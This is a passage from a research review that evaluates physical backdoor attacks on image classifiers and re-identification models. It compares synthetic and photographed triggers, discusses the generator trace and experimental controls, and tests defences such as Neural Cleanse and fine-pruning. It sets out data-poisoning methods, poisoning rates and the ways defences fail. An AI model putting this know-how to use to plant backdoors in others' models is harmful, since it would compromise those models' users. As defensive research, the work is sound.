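| VGG19-BN | 10 | 97.6 | 74 | 100 | 68 |

The percentages are consistent with tests on about 42 prints of dogs and 30 of food, so each figure could easily be off by several points. Even so, the prints scored higher than the real objects in every case, by 16 to 38 points.

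Printing and photographing an image blurs it, changes its colours and may tilt it slightly, but the flower keeps the petals, size, position and shadow that the editor drew. A classifier that has learned how this editor draws flowers can still recognise the drawing on paper. A real flower has depth, so it looks different from the side. It may also hang behind the dog's ear, and its shadow depends on the light in the room. The print test shows that the trigger still works after being printed and photographed, but a classifier can pass it without responding to real flowers.

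Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPhysBA*, made the same criticism of an earlier version of the work by Wang and colleagues, which relied on prints alone, objecting that a rephotographed print leaves out the changes of viewpoint in a three-dimensional scene. The later version addresses this by testing real objects, and its results show how much the prints had overstated the attack's success.

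Prints are still useful for ruling out weak triggers. The black-and-white grid that Wang and colleagues used as a digital trigger had an ASR of 99.6% on edited pictures of dogs and 0% on prints. A researcher can test prints in an afternoon and drop any trigger that fails before staging scenes with real objects.

In the print tests, WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding an object, reached an ASR of 97% on prints of food with ResNet-18 at a 10% poisoning rate. This ASR is meaningless because the same classifier had an accuracy of 3% on prints without the trigger, evidently calling nearly everything "bread". Judged by ASR alone, WaNet would look like one of the strongest attacks in the study.

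### A purple bag in front of surveillance cameras

Sun and colleagues attacked person re-identification, a retrieval task in which the system ranks stored pictures by how closely they match a new one, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. The attack counts as a success if the target person appears anywhere in the top ten. An attack on a classifier succeeds only if the classifier gives the target class as its single answer, so this study's ASR is not directly comparable with the others.

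In one study, the trigger was a purple shoulder bag. To test the classifier on the real bag, the researchers collected 2,478 pictures of 141 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without it. They poisoned 20% of the training pictures in Market-1501, a public collection of pictures of 1,501 pedestrians, and compared three ways of adding the bag. All three results are for one re-identification model, PCB.

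| How the bag got into the training pictures | Real ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Pasted | 43.8 |
| Drawn by a diffusion model | 57.9 |
| Drawn by a diffusion model with similarity guidance | 69.4 |

Similarity guidance uses a second re-identification model, already trained on ordinary pictures. At each step of the noise removal, the program passes an estimate of the finished picture to this model, then adjusts the next step so that the model can still recognise the pedestrian. Sun and colleagues added this guidance because ordinary diffusion models handle small, blurry surveillance pictures poorly and tend to produce a bag that looks stuck on.

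The guidance measures whether the person is still recognisable but never compares the drawn bag with a photograph of the real one, so its benefit for the real ASR is indirect. Sun and colleagues report a gain of 11.5 points over ordinary diffusion, which gained 14.1 points over pasting. This order agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for green glasses. But the gains come from one object and one model, PCB, which had the lowest real ASR of the six models the researchers trained on Market-1501, so guidance may add less where the real ASR is already high.

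Even with guidance, the attack success rate (ASR) on photographs of the real object was 26 points below the digital ASR of 95.8%. Across the six models and two training datasets, the ASR on photographs ranged from 69% to 94%. The abstract claims a success rate above 90% in both the digital and the physical domain, but this is true of only two of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Even without a backdoor, two of the six models trained on Market-1501 put the right person in the top ten for fewer than 20% of the real test pictures. Their backdoored versions had real ASRs of 82% and 84%. A high real ASR also came with poor performance on ordinary inputs in Yang and colleagues' generated datasets. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the models without a backdoor put the target person in the top ten by mistake.

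They also ran a test without a real camera. They trained two models on pictures of virtual people, using the diffusion model to add bags to some of the pictures, and then built 50 new virtual characters, some of whom carried a modelled purple bag. The ASR was 56% and 66% on the modelled bags, compared with 91% and 97% on bags from the diffusion model. A large drop can evidently occur when the bag comes from a different source, even without photography.

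### How many photographs, and of what

Estimating a real ASR near 65% to within 5 points either way requires about 350 independent photographs, and estimating it to within 3 points requires about 970. Yang and colleagues' 601 ball photographs look sufficient by this standard, since they give a margin of about 3 points around 80.5%.

Photographs of the same cat are not independent, however. If the classifier fails on a black cat once, it will probably fail on it again from another angle. When a test has $n$ photographs, with $m$ of each subject, and the results for one subject have a correlation of $c$, the test is worth about

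$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

independent photographs. With 20 pictures per subject and a correlation of 0.2, 601 photographs are worth about 125, and the margin grows from 3 points to 7. Yang and colleagues give the number of photographs in each class but not the number of different dogs or chairs. A researcher with a limited budget should photograph more subjects and take fewer pictures of each.

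The most informative design takes two photographs of every scene, one with the trigger and one without, from the same position and in the same light. If the classifier labels a scene "cat" without a tennis ball on the floor and "dog" with one, the ball caused the change. The share of scenes that change in this way measures the trigger's effect better than the plain ASR, because it leaves out the cats that the classifier would have labelled dogs anyway. The photographs without the ball also give the clean accuracy on real images. It is also important to report results for each class separately, since a pooled figure gives most weight to the subjects that were easiest to photograph, and cats and chairs make up two thirds of the ball photographs that don't show dogs.

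None of the three groups trained the same classifier on photographs of the trigger and tested it on the same pictures. A real ASR of 65% could therefore reflect poor training images or difficult test scenes. With photographed tennis balls in training, Dao and colleagues reached 73% to 90% on their own test, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard. This comparison would need a few hundred more photographs for training. In their earlier collection, Dao and colleagues took about 350 pictures a day. At that pace, a test with 350 pairs would take two days, and the extra training pictures perhaps one more.

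## What else the classifier may have learned

One of the classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained responded to a red flower in 95.7% of edited test images but only 65% of photographs. The gap may exist because drawn flowers look different from real ones, but the classifier may also have responded to something in the edited images unrelated to flowers. Researchers have to rule out such explanations before treating a high synthetic ASR as evidence of a physical backdoor, and a high real ASR rules out only some of them.

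### The generator trace as a second trigger

In that experiment, and in the editing experiments of Yang and colleagues, only the poisoned images were edited, so every edited image in the training set had the target label. Detecting the generator trace would therefore lower the training loss just as well as detecting the flower. If the classifier learns both, it has two triggers, and the edited test images contain both.

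There is good evidence that a classifier can learn such a trace. Rajan and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, trained detectors of generated images on real photographs and reconstructions of them. They made the reconstructions by passing each photograph once through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder (its encoder and decoder), skipping the noise removal and requesting no change to the image. Because the decoder also produces every image the model generates, they reasoned that the reconstructions would have the same fingerprint as generated images.

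*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeats this experiment with two autoencoders, including the one from Stable Diffusion 3. The reconstructions looked identical to the photographs. But in an analysis of spatial frequencies, which separates fine detail from coarse, they resembled generated images. A simple classifier trained on the pairs of photographs and reconstructions could detect images from generators with the same autoencoder. It did poorly on images from other generators, so the trace seems specific to the autoencoder.

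These detectors only had to learn the trace, whereas a backdoored classifier must also learn to recognise objects, and perhaps 5% of its training images carry the trace. The experiments therefore show that the trace is learnable, but not that a backdoored classifier relies on it. Newer autoencoders may also leave a fainter trace. *VIVAT* (2025) lists five common artefacts in the type of autoencoder that many text-to-image models use, and proposes training changes that reduce them. Its tests measure picture quality, though, and images that look better can still be easy for a classifier to detect.

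The classifier may also learn other differences between the image files. If the photographs are JPEGs of many sizes and the editor saves every picture as an uncompressed square, the classifier can tell them apart without any trace from the autoencoder. Researchers should save all the images at the same size, in the same format and with the same compression.

Ordinary training methods can also strengthen the link between the trace and the target class. Developers usually train on random crops, which are parts of a picture enlarged to full size. Wang and colleagues did this, and Yang and colleagues used a standard set of training changes that normally includes it. Suppose each crop is 60% as wide and 60% as high as the picture. Every crop then contains the centre of a ball in the middle of the picture. If the ball is centred horizontally but a tenth of the way up from the bottom, only a quarter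 of the crops contain its centre. Most of the other crops show a cat labelled "dog" with little or no ball, so the trace is the only consistent sign of that label.

Wang and colleagues placed their black-and-white grid closer to the centre so that cropping would not remove it. The editor chose the position of the flowers.

### How much of the synthetic ASR the trace explains

Suppose the object activates the backdoor in an edited image with probability $b$ and the trace does so with probability $t$. If the two are independent, the synthetic ASR is

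$$1 - (1-b)(1-t).$$

The two published rates fit two explanations equally well. If a drawn flower works as often as a real one, $b$ is 65%, and the trace would have to work in 88% of edited images to give an ASR of 95.7%. If the trace has no effect, the drawn flower must work in 95.7% of edited images.

Other results suggest that the trace is not the main cause. In Yang and colleagues' editing experiments, the synthetic ASR was between 76% and 80%, even though the test images had also been through the editor. A trace that worked reliably would have produced an ASR near 100%.

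Wang and colleagues' experiment with bowls supports the same conclusion. The poisoning rate for bowls was not far below the rate for nuts and strawberries, yet the ASR was much lower. If the classifier had relied mainly on the trace, the choice of object would hardly have affected the ASR.

The same researchers blurred their edited test images of red flowers, added noise, and compressed them at JPEG quality settings from 30 down to 1. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible digital triggers in the comparison. Many of these are faint patterns across the whole picture, like a generator trace, so the flower attack should have failed too if the classifier relied on that trace. But the flower was more robust overall than any other trigger. Printing an image and photographing the print should also weaken a faint trace, but the prints still had a much higher ASR than real flowers.

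The way the editor draws the object is therefore a better explanation for most of the gap in this study. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the trace may survive compression or printing. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* reports that detectors trained on reconstructions withstand interference better than those trained on ordinary generated images.

### What photographs rule out

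A photograph of a real tennis ball doesn't contain the generator's trace, so the trace cannot explain a successful attack on it. If the real ASR is well above the rate for the same scenes without a ball, the classifier has learned something about the object.

The classifier may have learned the editor's trace as well as the ball. A backdoor with a real ASR of 80% could also respond to a photograph of a cat that someone has retouched with the same editor, with no ball in it. The trace can also weaken the physical backdoor. Once the classifier recognises most poisoned images by their trace, their loss is already small, so further training does little to improve its detection of balls. A low real ASR may then result from leaving the clean images unedited, which made the trace a way to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, even if the editor drew the balls well.

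Success on photographs also doesn't show which features of the ball the classifier responds to. It might respond to any round, yellow-green object, or to any small object on the floor beside an animal. Yang and colleagues examined this with heat maps like those Wenger and colleagues made for earrings. The backdoored classifiers' heat maps highlighted the trigger in photographs with a ball or a book, and the main subject in photographs without one. This is reassuring, but the published maps cover only a few examples, and a map can't show whether the classifier is responding to tennis balls specifically or to round objects in general.

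### The size and variety of drawn objects

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the generated triggers were larger than the edited ones and probably nearer the centre. Random cropping would remove them less often, so the same number of poisoned images would give the classifier more useful views of the trigger.

Sun and colleagues largely avoided this problem when they compared drawn and pasted bags. A program that estimates body posture marked a box between the pedestrian's shoulder and wrist, and the diffusion model drew the purple bag inside it. For the comparison, they pasted a picture of the bag into the same box. The drawn bag's 14-point advantage in real ASR is therefore unlikely to come from its position, and the box also limited the difference in size.

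A researcher could do the same with tennis balls. A program would outline the ball in each generated picture, and an editor that accepts a marked area would draw a ball of the same size in the same place in a photograph. If size and position explain why the generated balls worked better, the two routes should have similar real ASRs. Separate results for large and small balls in the test photographs would also help, because a classifier trained mainly on large balls should fail mainly on small ones.

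Books are harder to match because the generator may draw only some kinds of book. Yang and colleagues attribute the book's lower ASR on photographs to this, and their generation experiments support that explanation. The clean training images in that route were almost certainly generated too, so the trace was present throughout the training set and did not distinguish the poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the book's ASR was still 39 points lower on photographs than on synthetic images, while the ball's was slightly higher on photographs.

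When the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 30%, the real ASR rose by 26 points for the book and by less than one point for the ball. This may be because more generated books add new colours and shapes, while more tennis balls mostly repeat what the classifier has already seen. The ball's ASR also had little room to rise, since it was already above 90%. The book classifiers misclassified many ordinary photographs, so they may also have become more likely to label images "dog" in general.

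Sun and colleagues report a different pattern across several poisoning rates. The digital ASR stayed above 95%, but the real ASR declined slightly, which they attribute to overfitting to digital features. Their diffusion model worked from a reference picture of the bag, so more poisoned images would have added little variety and given the classifier more chances to learn how the model renders that bag. The task was also different, so this explanation is tentative.

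A direct test of variety would use the same editor and the same number of images with two sets of instructions. One set would specify only "a book", while the other would specify thin and thick books, open and closed books, and a wide range of colours. The detailed instructions should raise the real ASR if the problem is a narrow range of drawn books, but should help much less if the editor draws all books unrealistically, for example with meaningless lettering on the covers.

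### Training sets without photographs

When every training image is synthetic, the domain gap affects all the classes as well as the trigger. In Yang and colleagues' results, the best estimate of the accuracy lost to this gap is the difference between the two routes in clean accuracy on real photographs, 17 to 20 points at a poisoning rate of 10%. The full drop from synthetic test images to photographs overstates the loss, because the classifiers trained on ImageNet also lost accuracy on the new photographs.

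Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the diversity of the generated images. They cite *Fake It Till You Make It*, a 2023 study by Sarıyıldız and colleagues that used synthetic copies of ImageNet, and they took their prompt format from it. Their figures come from a version of Stable Diffusion from the same period, so they are weak evidence of what a current generator can do. A researcher with a newer generator should measure the gap again before adding a trigger, by training a classifier on clean synthetic images and testing it on photographs.

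Adding some real photographs to the training set should narrow the gap, but it can also make the trace informative again. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) examines a similar problem in methods that use synthetic images to correct biased collections. Suppose most photographs of big dogs in a collection were taken outdoors, and a researcher balances them with generated pictures of big dogs indoors. The classifier can then learn that a synthetic indoor picture means a big dog. The paper's solution is to train on balanced synthetic images first and on photographs afterwards, so that no stage mixes the two.

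This works less well for a backdoor. If all the triggered images are in the synthetic stage, the classifier then trains on photographs in which nothing links the ball to "dog", and it may lose the backdoor. If they are in the photographic stage, they are the only synthetic images there, and the classifier can again identify them by the trace. Passing the clean photographs through the generator's autoencoder and training on everything together is simpler, though it slightly degrades the photographs.

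### Controls and predictions

The table lists experiments that can tell these explanations apart, for a backdoor with a tennis ball as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. The last column covers published studies of physical triggers, including some that used photographs in training.

| Control | Result if the ball activates the backdoor | Result that suggests another cause | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
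| Test on edited images without the ball | "Dog" as often as for the original photographs | "Dog" much more often, because of the trace | None of the three groups that used generated triggers |
| Add edited images without the ball, correctly labelled, to the training set | Synthetic ASR hardly changes | Synthetic ASR falls, because the trace had raised it | None of the three groups |
| Pass the clean training images through the same generator | Synthetic ASR hardly changes | Synthetic ASR falls, because the trace had raised it | None as a comparison; Yang and colleagues almost certainly used generated clean images in one route |
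| Match the size of edited and generated balls | The two routes still differ | The difference disappears, because size caused it | Sun and colleagues in part, for drawn and pasted bags |
| Test on look-alike objects | Few are labelled "dog" | Many are, because the backdoor responds to a broader category | Dao and colleagues, for photographed triggers |
| Test a classifier without a backdoor on the triggered photographs | Far fewer are labelled "dog" than by the backdoored classifier | A similar share is, because of the photographs or the classes | Dao and colleagues for one pair of people; Wenger and colleagues for faces |

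The researcher can make edited images without the ball by passing photographs through the autoencoder. This takes one step per image, but it reproduces only the trace left by the encoder and decoder. Running the full editor with an instruction for a minor change also reproduces any trace left by noise removal. A stricter test is to have the editor add a different object, such as a red cushion, because the classifier may have learned that any object the editor draws means "dog".

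The number of such images matters when they go into the training set. Suppose a researcher adds 937 edited images without a ball, evenly divided among the five classes, to a set with 937 poisoned ones. A classifier that labelled every edited image "dog" would be wrong about 750 of the added images, so relying on the trace alone would no longer give a low loss. But 60% of the edited images would have the label "dog", so the trace would still be a useful clue. Passing every clean image through the same editor removes that clue.

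Look-alikes for a tennis ball could include a lemon, a green apple and a plain yellow ball. Dao and colleagues changed their attack to make the trigger work less often for other people. With the fake beard, the change reduced false activations from 12.5% to 3.9% when other people wore it, but only from 50.8% to 49.7% for look-alikes of the beard. Testing the trigger object on other subjects therefore can't replace testing look-alikes.

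The baseline from a classifier without a backdoor depends on the classes as well as the object. Dao and colleagues' 26% baseline for sunglasses applied to only one pair of people. For the other four pairs, the sunglasses never succeeded, even after the researchers added pictures of the target person wearing them. When they removed training images with features that strongly resembled the trigger, the ASR fell sharply, which supports their view that the target person's own eyeglasses caused the high baseline. Yang and colleagues published heat maps from a classifier without a backdoor for photographs of balls and books, but did not report how often it labelled those photographs "dog".

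Wang and colleagues' face-verification results show why this baseline matters. Two digital attacks they tested for comparison had ASRs of 48.9% and 49.1% on digital images, and 48.0% and 47.5% on photographed prints. Such similar figures from two unrelated attacks suggest that a model with no working backdoor might score nearly 50% on this test. If so, the real ASRs of 63% for pasted glasses and 81% for generated ones are less impressive than they look, though the generated glasses still do better.

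### The matched comparison

The most decisive experiment is to train two classifiers on the same clean images, adding photographed triggered images to one training set and an equal number of synthetic ones to the other, and then test both on the same photographs. Dao, Doan and Wong did this in 2026 with pasted objects, but none of the three groups that used generated triggers made this comparison with their own images.

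The clean images must also include photographs from the same camera and rooms as the triggered ones. The researcher can do this by photographing each of 400 scenes of cats, bags, bottles and chairs twice, once with a tennis ball and once without. The photographs without the ball go into both training sets with correct labels. One set also receives the photographs with the ball, labelled "dog". The other receives copies of the ball-free photographs, also labelled "dog", with a ball drawn at the same place and size as in the real scene. Both sets also contain the 18,741 ImageNet photographs, so each has a poisoning rate of about 2%.

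If the edited balls do worse, two more classifiers can help explain why. Their training sets contain the same images, but every image, clean or triggered, first passes through the editor's autoencoder. The table gives invented figures for the real ASR, in per cent, expected under two of the explanations.

| Training set | If the trace is the problem | If the drawn balls look wrong |
|---|---|---|
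| Photographed balls | 85 | 85 |
| Edited balls | 65 | 65 |
| Photographed balls, all images through the autoencoder | 83 | 83 |
| Edited balls, all images through the autoencoder | 82 | 64 |

Once every image carries the trace, the classifier can no longer use it to recognise the poisoned ones. The edited balls should then work almost as well as the photographed ones unless they look wrong. The third row shows how much the autoencoder itself reduces the ASR on ordinary photographs.

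Testing all the classifiers on the same photographs makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, of 400 triggered photographs without dogs, 60 activate only the backdoor learned from photographed balls and 20 activate only the one learned from edited balls. The difference in real ASR is then 10 points, plus or minus about 4.

That margin doesn't include variation between training runs. In one of Dao and colleagues' clean-label experiments, the ASR averaged 51% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 18 points, so a single run for each training set could easily rank the two sets wrongly. Dirty-label backdoors probably vary less. If their standard deviation were 5 points, five runs for each training set would give a margin of about 7 points on the difference between the averages. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, because a few runs may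 show no significant difference even when there is a substantial one.

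## Testing defences on synthetic datasets

Researchers build synthetic backdoor datasets mainly to test defences. Defences should rank in the same order on synthetic triggers as on photographed ones, though the exact results can differ. None of the three groups that trained on generated triggers ran its defences on matching classifiers trained on photographs, so the evidence on whether the rankings agree comes from comparing separate studies.

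### How four common defences work

Neural Cleanse inspects a finished classifier. For each class $y$, it searches for a small patch that makes the classifier assign clean pictures to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_i \ell\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p,\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers, $p$ is the pattern on the patch, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search favours small masks. If a tennis ball activates a backdoor to "dog", a small yellow-green patch may be enough for "dog", while "chair" requires a much larger change. The anomaly index compares the mask size $s_y$ for one class with the median size $\tilde{s}$ over all classes:

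$$\frac{|s_y - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_k |s_k - \tilde{s}|}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. An index above 2 for a class with an unusually small mask indicates a backdoor.

The index is unstable when there are few classes. Suppose the mask covers 40 pixels for "dog" and 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels for the other four classes. The index for "dog" is then 4.7. If the other masks cover 90, 110, 130 and 140 pixels instead, the index for "dog" is only 2.4, although its mask is the same.

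STRIP checks each picture that the classifier receives. It blends the picture with $N$ random clean ones and calculates the average entropy of the classifier's answers:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}$$

Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for the $n$th blend. Blending usually makes the classifier uncertain, but if a trigger remains visible in the blends, the classifier keeps predicting "dog" and the entropy is low. With five classes, the entropy is 2.3 bits when all are equally likely and about 0.4 bits when "dog" has a probability of 95%.

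Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The defender runs clean pictures through the classifier, deletes the least active neurons, and retrains briefly on clean pictures to recover lost accuracy. This works only if the backdoor depends largely on neurons that the classifier doesn't need for clean pictures.

Neural Attention Distillation also requires clean pictures. The defender retrains a copy of the classifier on them, which usually weakens the backdoor in the copy. The defender then trains the original classifier to match the copy's attention maps, which record how strongly each region of a picture activates a layer.

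### Results for photographed triggers

Wenger and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and STRIP on their face-recognition models. They also tested two methods for finding poisoned pictures in the training set. Activation Clustering groups pictures by the neuron activity they cause, and Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers in that activity. They used a poisoning rate of 25% and ten target classes for each trigger. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected and the percentage of poisoned pictures that each of the other methods detected.

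| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |
| Average | 17 | 43 | 46 | 31 |

Activation Clustering's detection rate overstates its performance, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean pictures. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed a larger share of the clean pictures than of the poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that pictures with and without a physical trigger activate many of the same neurons. The correlation between their activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86, depending on the trigger and the layer. This overlap may not fully explain the result, because the last-layer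 correlation was 0.33 for sunglasses and 0.74 for the filled-in tattoo, yet the detection rates were almost the same.

Spectral Signatures found over 40% of the poisoned pictures, but removing everything it flagged and retraining lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 2%. The number of poisoned pictures left helps explain this. Removing 43% of the roughly 143 leaves about 82, which is still 16% of the training set if all 428 clean pictures stay. Wenger and colleagues had found that 15% to 25% was enough for a strong backdoor.

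The researchers set STRIP to flag 5% of clean pictures by mistake. They attribute its low detection rates to the way it blends each input with other pictures, which hides a bandana or a tattoo more easily than a bright digital pattern.

They assumed the defender had no trusted clean images for retraining, so they did not test fine-pruning. Their tests therefore overlap with those of Yang and colleagues only on Neural Cleanse and STRIP.

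### Opposite results for edited and generated images

Yang and colleagues tested all four defences described above on their five-class classifiers. The table shows their results for Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation. They don't give the poisoning rate for these tests, so the table gives the ASR before distillation as a range across all their published rates. They define ASR on synthetic test images and don't report real ASR after any defence.

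| Training images | Trigger | Anomaly index, no backdoor | Anomaly index, backdoor | ASR before distillation (%) | ASR after distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Ball | 1.52 | 1.68 | 77–80 | 62.4 |
| Edited | Book | 1.57 | 1.60 | 76–77 | 39.9 |
| Generated | Ball | 1.06 | 4.46 | 88–90 | 77.9 |
| Generated | Book | 1.31 | 2.19 | 97–98 | 89.7 |

In Neural Cleanse, an index above 2 indicates a backdoor, as Wenger and colleagues state. Yang and colleagues mistakenly write "below 2", but they apply the correct rule when they interpret their results. By this rule, Neural Cleanse missed both backdoors learned from edited images and detected both learned from generated ones.

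The detection of the generated book is uncertain. The two classifiers for generated images that have no backdoor have seen neither trigger, so their indices should be about the same. They differ by 0.25, probably because of chance in training or in the search for the patch. The book's index is only 0.19 above the threshold, so another run might not have detected it. The generated ball was detected much more clearly, with an index of 4.46.

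Yang and colleagues suggest that the generated triggers were easier to detect because they were larger. This is possible, but Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask, so a large trigger should be harder to detect unless a small part of it activates the backdoor.

Distillation, by contrast, worked better against the edited triggers than the generated ones. It lowered the ASR by about 36 points for the edited book and 14 to 18 points for the edited ball, but by only 7 to 13 points for the generated triggers. A researcher with only edited images would therefore conclude that distillation helps and Neural Cleanse does not, while one with only generated images would conclude that Neural Cleanse works and distillation does little.

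The two routes also differed in which object had the higher ASR after distillation. It was the ball with edited images and the book with generated ones.

Part of the difference may come from the clean images used for distillation. In the generation route, those images were probably generated too, since clean accuracy after distillation was 99.93%. A real defender would more likely use photographs, which might change the classifier more.

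STRIP and fine-pruning gave similar results for the two routes. Pictures with and without the trigger had similar entropy, so STRIP could not separate them. The ASR stayed high after the researchers pruned many filters. They show these results as graphs without detection rates, so readers cannot tell whether STRIP caught 5% of the triggered pictures or 30%, roughly its average on photographed triggers.

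Yang and colleagues conclude that their results agree with earlier studies of physical backdoors, because existing defences cannot effectively stop the attacks. This is weak evidence that synthetic and photographed datasets are equivalent, because the edited and generated datasets both fit the general claim that defences often fail, despite giving opposite results for Neural Cleanse. At least one of them must therefore differ from photographs of the same objects. The edited results are closer to those of Wenger and colleagues, whose photographed triggers Neural Cleanse usually missed, but their task was face recognition. Neural Cleanse missed even their most detectable trigger, the dot stickers, in four of ten models, so one classifier per trigger is too few for a firm comparison.

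### Disagreement about fine-pruning

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* covers fine-pruning and four other defences. Anti-backdoor learning finds training images that the network learns unusually fast, then trains the network to forget them. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes neurons unusually sensitive to small changes in their parameters. Distribution-based pruning, the name used in the paper's table, deletes neurons whose activity has an unusual distribution. Adversarial unlearning repeatedly finds image changes that mislead the classifier and trains it to ignore them.

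The table gives results in per cent for dog-breed classifiers trained on edited images at a poisoning rate of 5%. The test images must also have been edited, because percentages such as 64.72 cannot come from the study's sets of 100 photographs.

| Defence | Red flower, ASR | Red flower, clean accuracy | Harness, ASR | Harness, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
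| Anti-backdoor learning | 64.7 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 16.2 | 82.0 | 60.2 | 85.7 |
| Distribution-based pruning | 87.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.4 | 80.7 | 26.5 | 79.5 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 16.4 | 81.9 | 1.4 | 79.2 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning greatly weakened both backdoors but lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 11 points. Yang and colleagues found that it barely helped, although both groups used ResNet-18 and edited images. Yang and colleagues describe only the pruning step, which may explain the difference. If Wang and colleagues also retrained the network on clean images, the retraining may have removed much of the backdoor. The studies also differed in their triggers, image editors and number of classes, so neither is enough to conclude that fine-pruning fails against physical triggers.

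Even within this study, the ranking of defences depends on the trigger object. Adversarial neuron pruning gave the lowest ASR for the flower but the third lowest for the harness.

A defence can lower the ASR without restoring the classifier's accuracy on images with the trigger. After adversarial unlearning, the classifier assigned only 1.4% of dogs with a harness to the target breed, but it classified only 51% of them correctly, compared with 79% of ordinary test pictures. The harness, or the editing, still caused many errors.

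### A defence tested on the real object

Sun and colleagues tested their causality-based defence on both generated and real versions of their purple bag trigger. The defence assumes that a network learns a backdoor sooner than ordinary features. The defender trains one model briefly, so that it mostly captures the backdoor, then trains a second model with a penalty for sharing information with the first.

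The tests covered two person re-identification models, Swin and PCB, on Market-1501 and MSMT17, a larger collection with pictures of 4,101 pedestrians. The table shows each rate before and after the defence, in per cent. Accuracy is how often the correct person appears in the top ten matches for an ordinary picture.

| Model and dataset | ASR, generated bag | ASR, real bag | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
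| Swin, Market-1501 | 96.4 → 91.7 | 94.4 → 86.5 | 96.0 → 94.8 |
| Swin, MSMT17 | 88.6 → 86.7 | 83.2 → 80.1 | 71.1 → 66.0 |
| PCB, Market-1501 | 95.8 → 94.0 | 69.4 → 66.8 | 95.2 → 91.8 |
| PCB, MSMT17 | 87.2 → 83.2 | 82.3 → 75.1 | 68.1 → 62.3 |

The defence did little in any of the four cases. Sun and colleagues believe this is because the bag resembles ordinary features of pedestrians, so the network doesn't learn it unusually early.

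In all four cases, the ASR fell about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much on the real bag as on the generated one. The generated test therefore understated the defence's effect, but it ranked the cases correctly, from Swin on Market-1501 (largest drop) to PCB on Market-1501 (smallest). Elsewhere, Sun and colleagues give the real ASR for Swin on MSMT17 before the defence as 85.6% instead of 83.2%. That figure would raise the factor for this case to about 3, but the order would be the same.

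This is encouraging evidence for using synthetic tests to compare models under one defence. Four models would fall into the same order by chance only about 4% of the time. But the comparison doesn't show that synthetic tests rank different defences correctly. All four models also learned the backdoor from generated bags, so the results may not apply to a backdoor learned from photographs.

Sun and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, removing neurons from the chosen layers until only 5% remained. The ASR fell, but so did performance on ordinary pictures.

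### A detector for object triggers

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) adapts the idea behind Neural Cleanse to real objects. The method finds a pattern that makes a network give the target answer, then searches a library of 50 accessories, such as hats and sunglasses, for objects that resemble it. It pastes each object onto clean faces where the object best matches the pattern and measures how often the network gives the target answer.

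The library objects were similar to the attackers' triggers but not identical. For 74% of the 50 backdoored networks, the top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour, compared with 56% for a simple search that tried each object at many positions and sizes. With 101 unrelated objects added to the library, the rates fell to 68% and 38%.

Deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all was harder. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the detector flagged half of the clean ones at the chosen threshold. Raj and colleagues attribute these alarms to backdoors that nobody planted. That may be true, but a defender still couldn't use the alarm to tell a poisoned network from an ordinary one. They also report detecting 94% of the backdoored networks, although a share of ten networks can only be a multiple of 10%.

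They used pasted accessories in both training and testing, so their results don't show how well the method finds a backdoor learned from photographs, which could be much more specific. In one test by Wenger and colleagues, only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated a backdoor trained on a particular pair. A library without that one pair would have missed it. The researchers traced this specificity to three volunteers who wore eyeglasses in the clean training pictures. When they left those volunteers out, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

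Generated datasets may make this detector look better than it is. If the generated images show many designs of sunglasses, the classifier probably learns to respond to sunglasses in general, so almost any pair in the library will activate the backdoor.

### What a defence benchmark should report

A sound benchmark would run every defence on matched classifiers, some trained on photographed triggers and some on synthetic ones, and test the results on the same photographs. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings of $k$ defences agree:

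$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{k(k-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of defences that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give a $\tau$ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. For the five defences that Wang and colleagues tested, the rankings by ASR for the flower and the harness agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, so $\tau$ is 0.6. Agreement between synthetic and photographed versions of one object is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The benchmark also needs at least two photographed objects, to show how much the ranking changes from one object to another when every image is a photograph.

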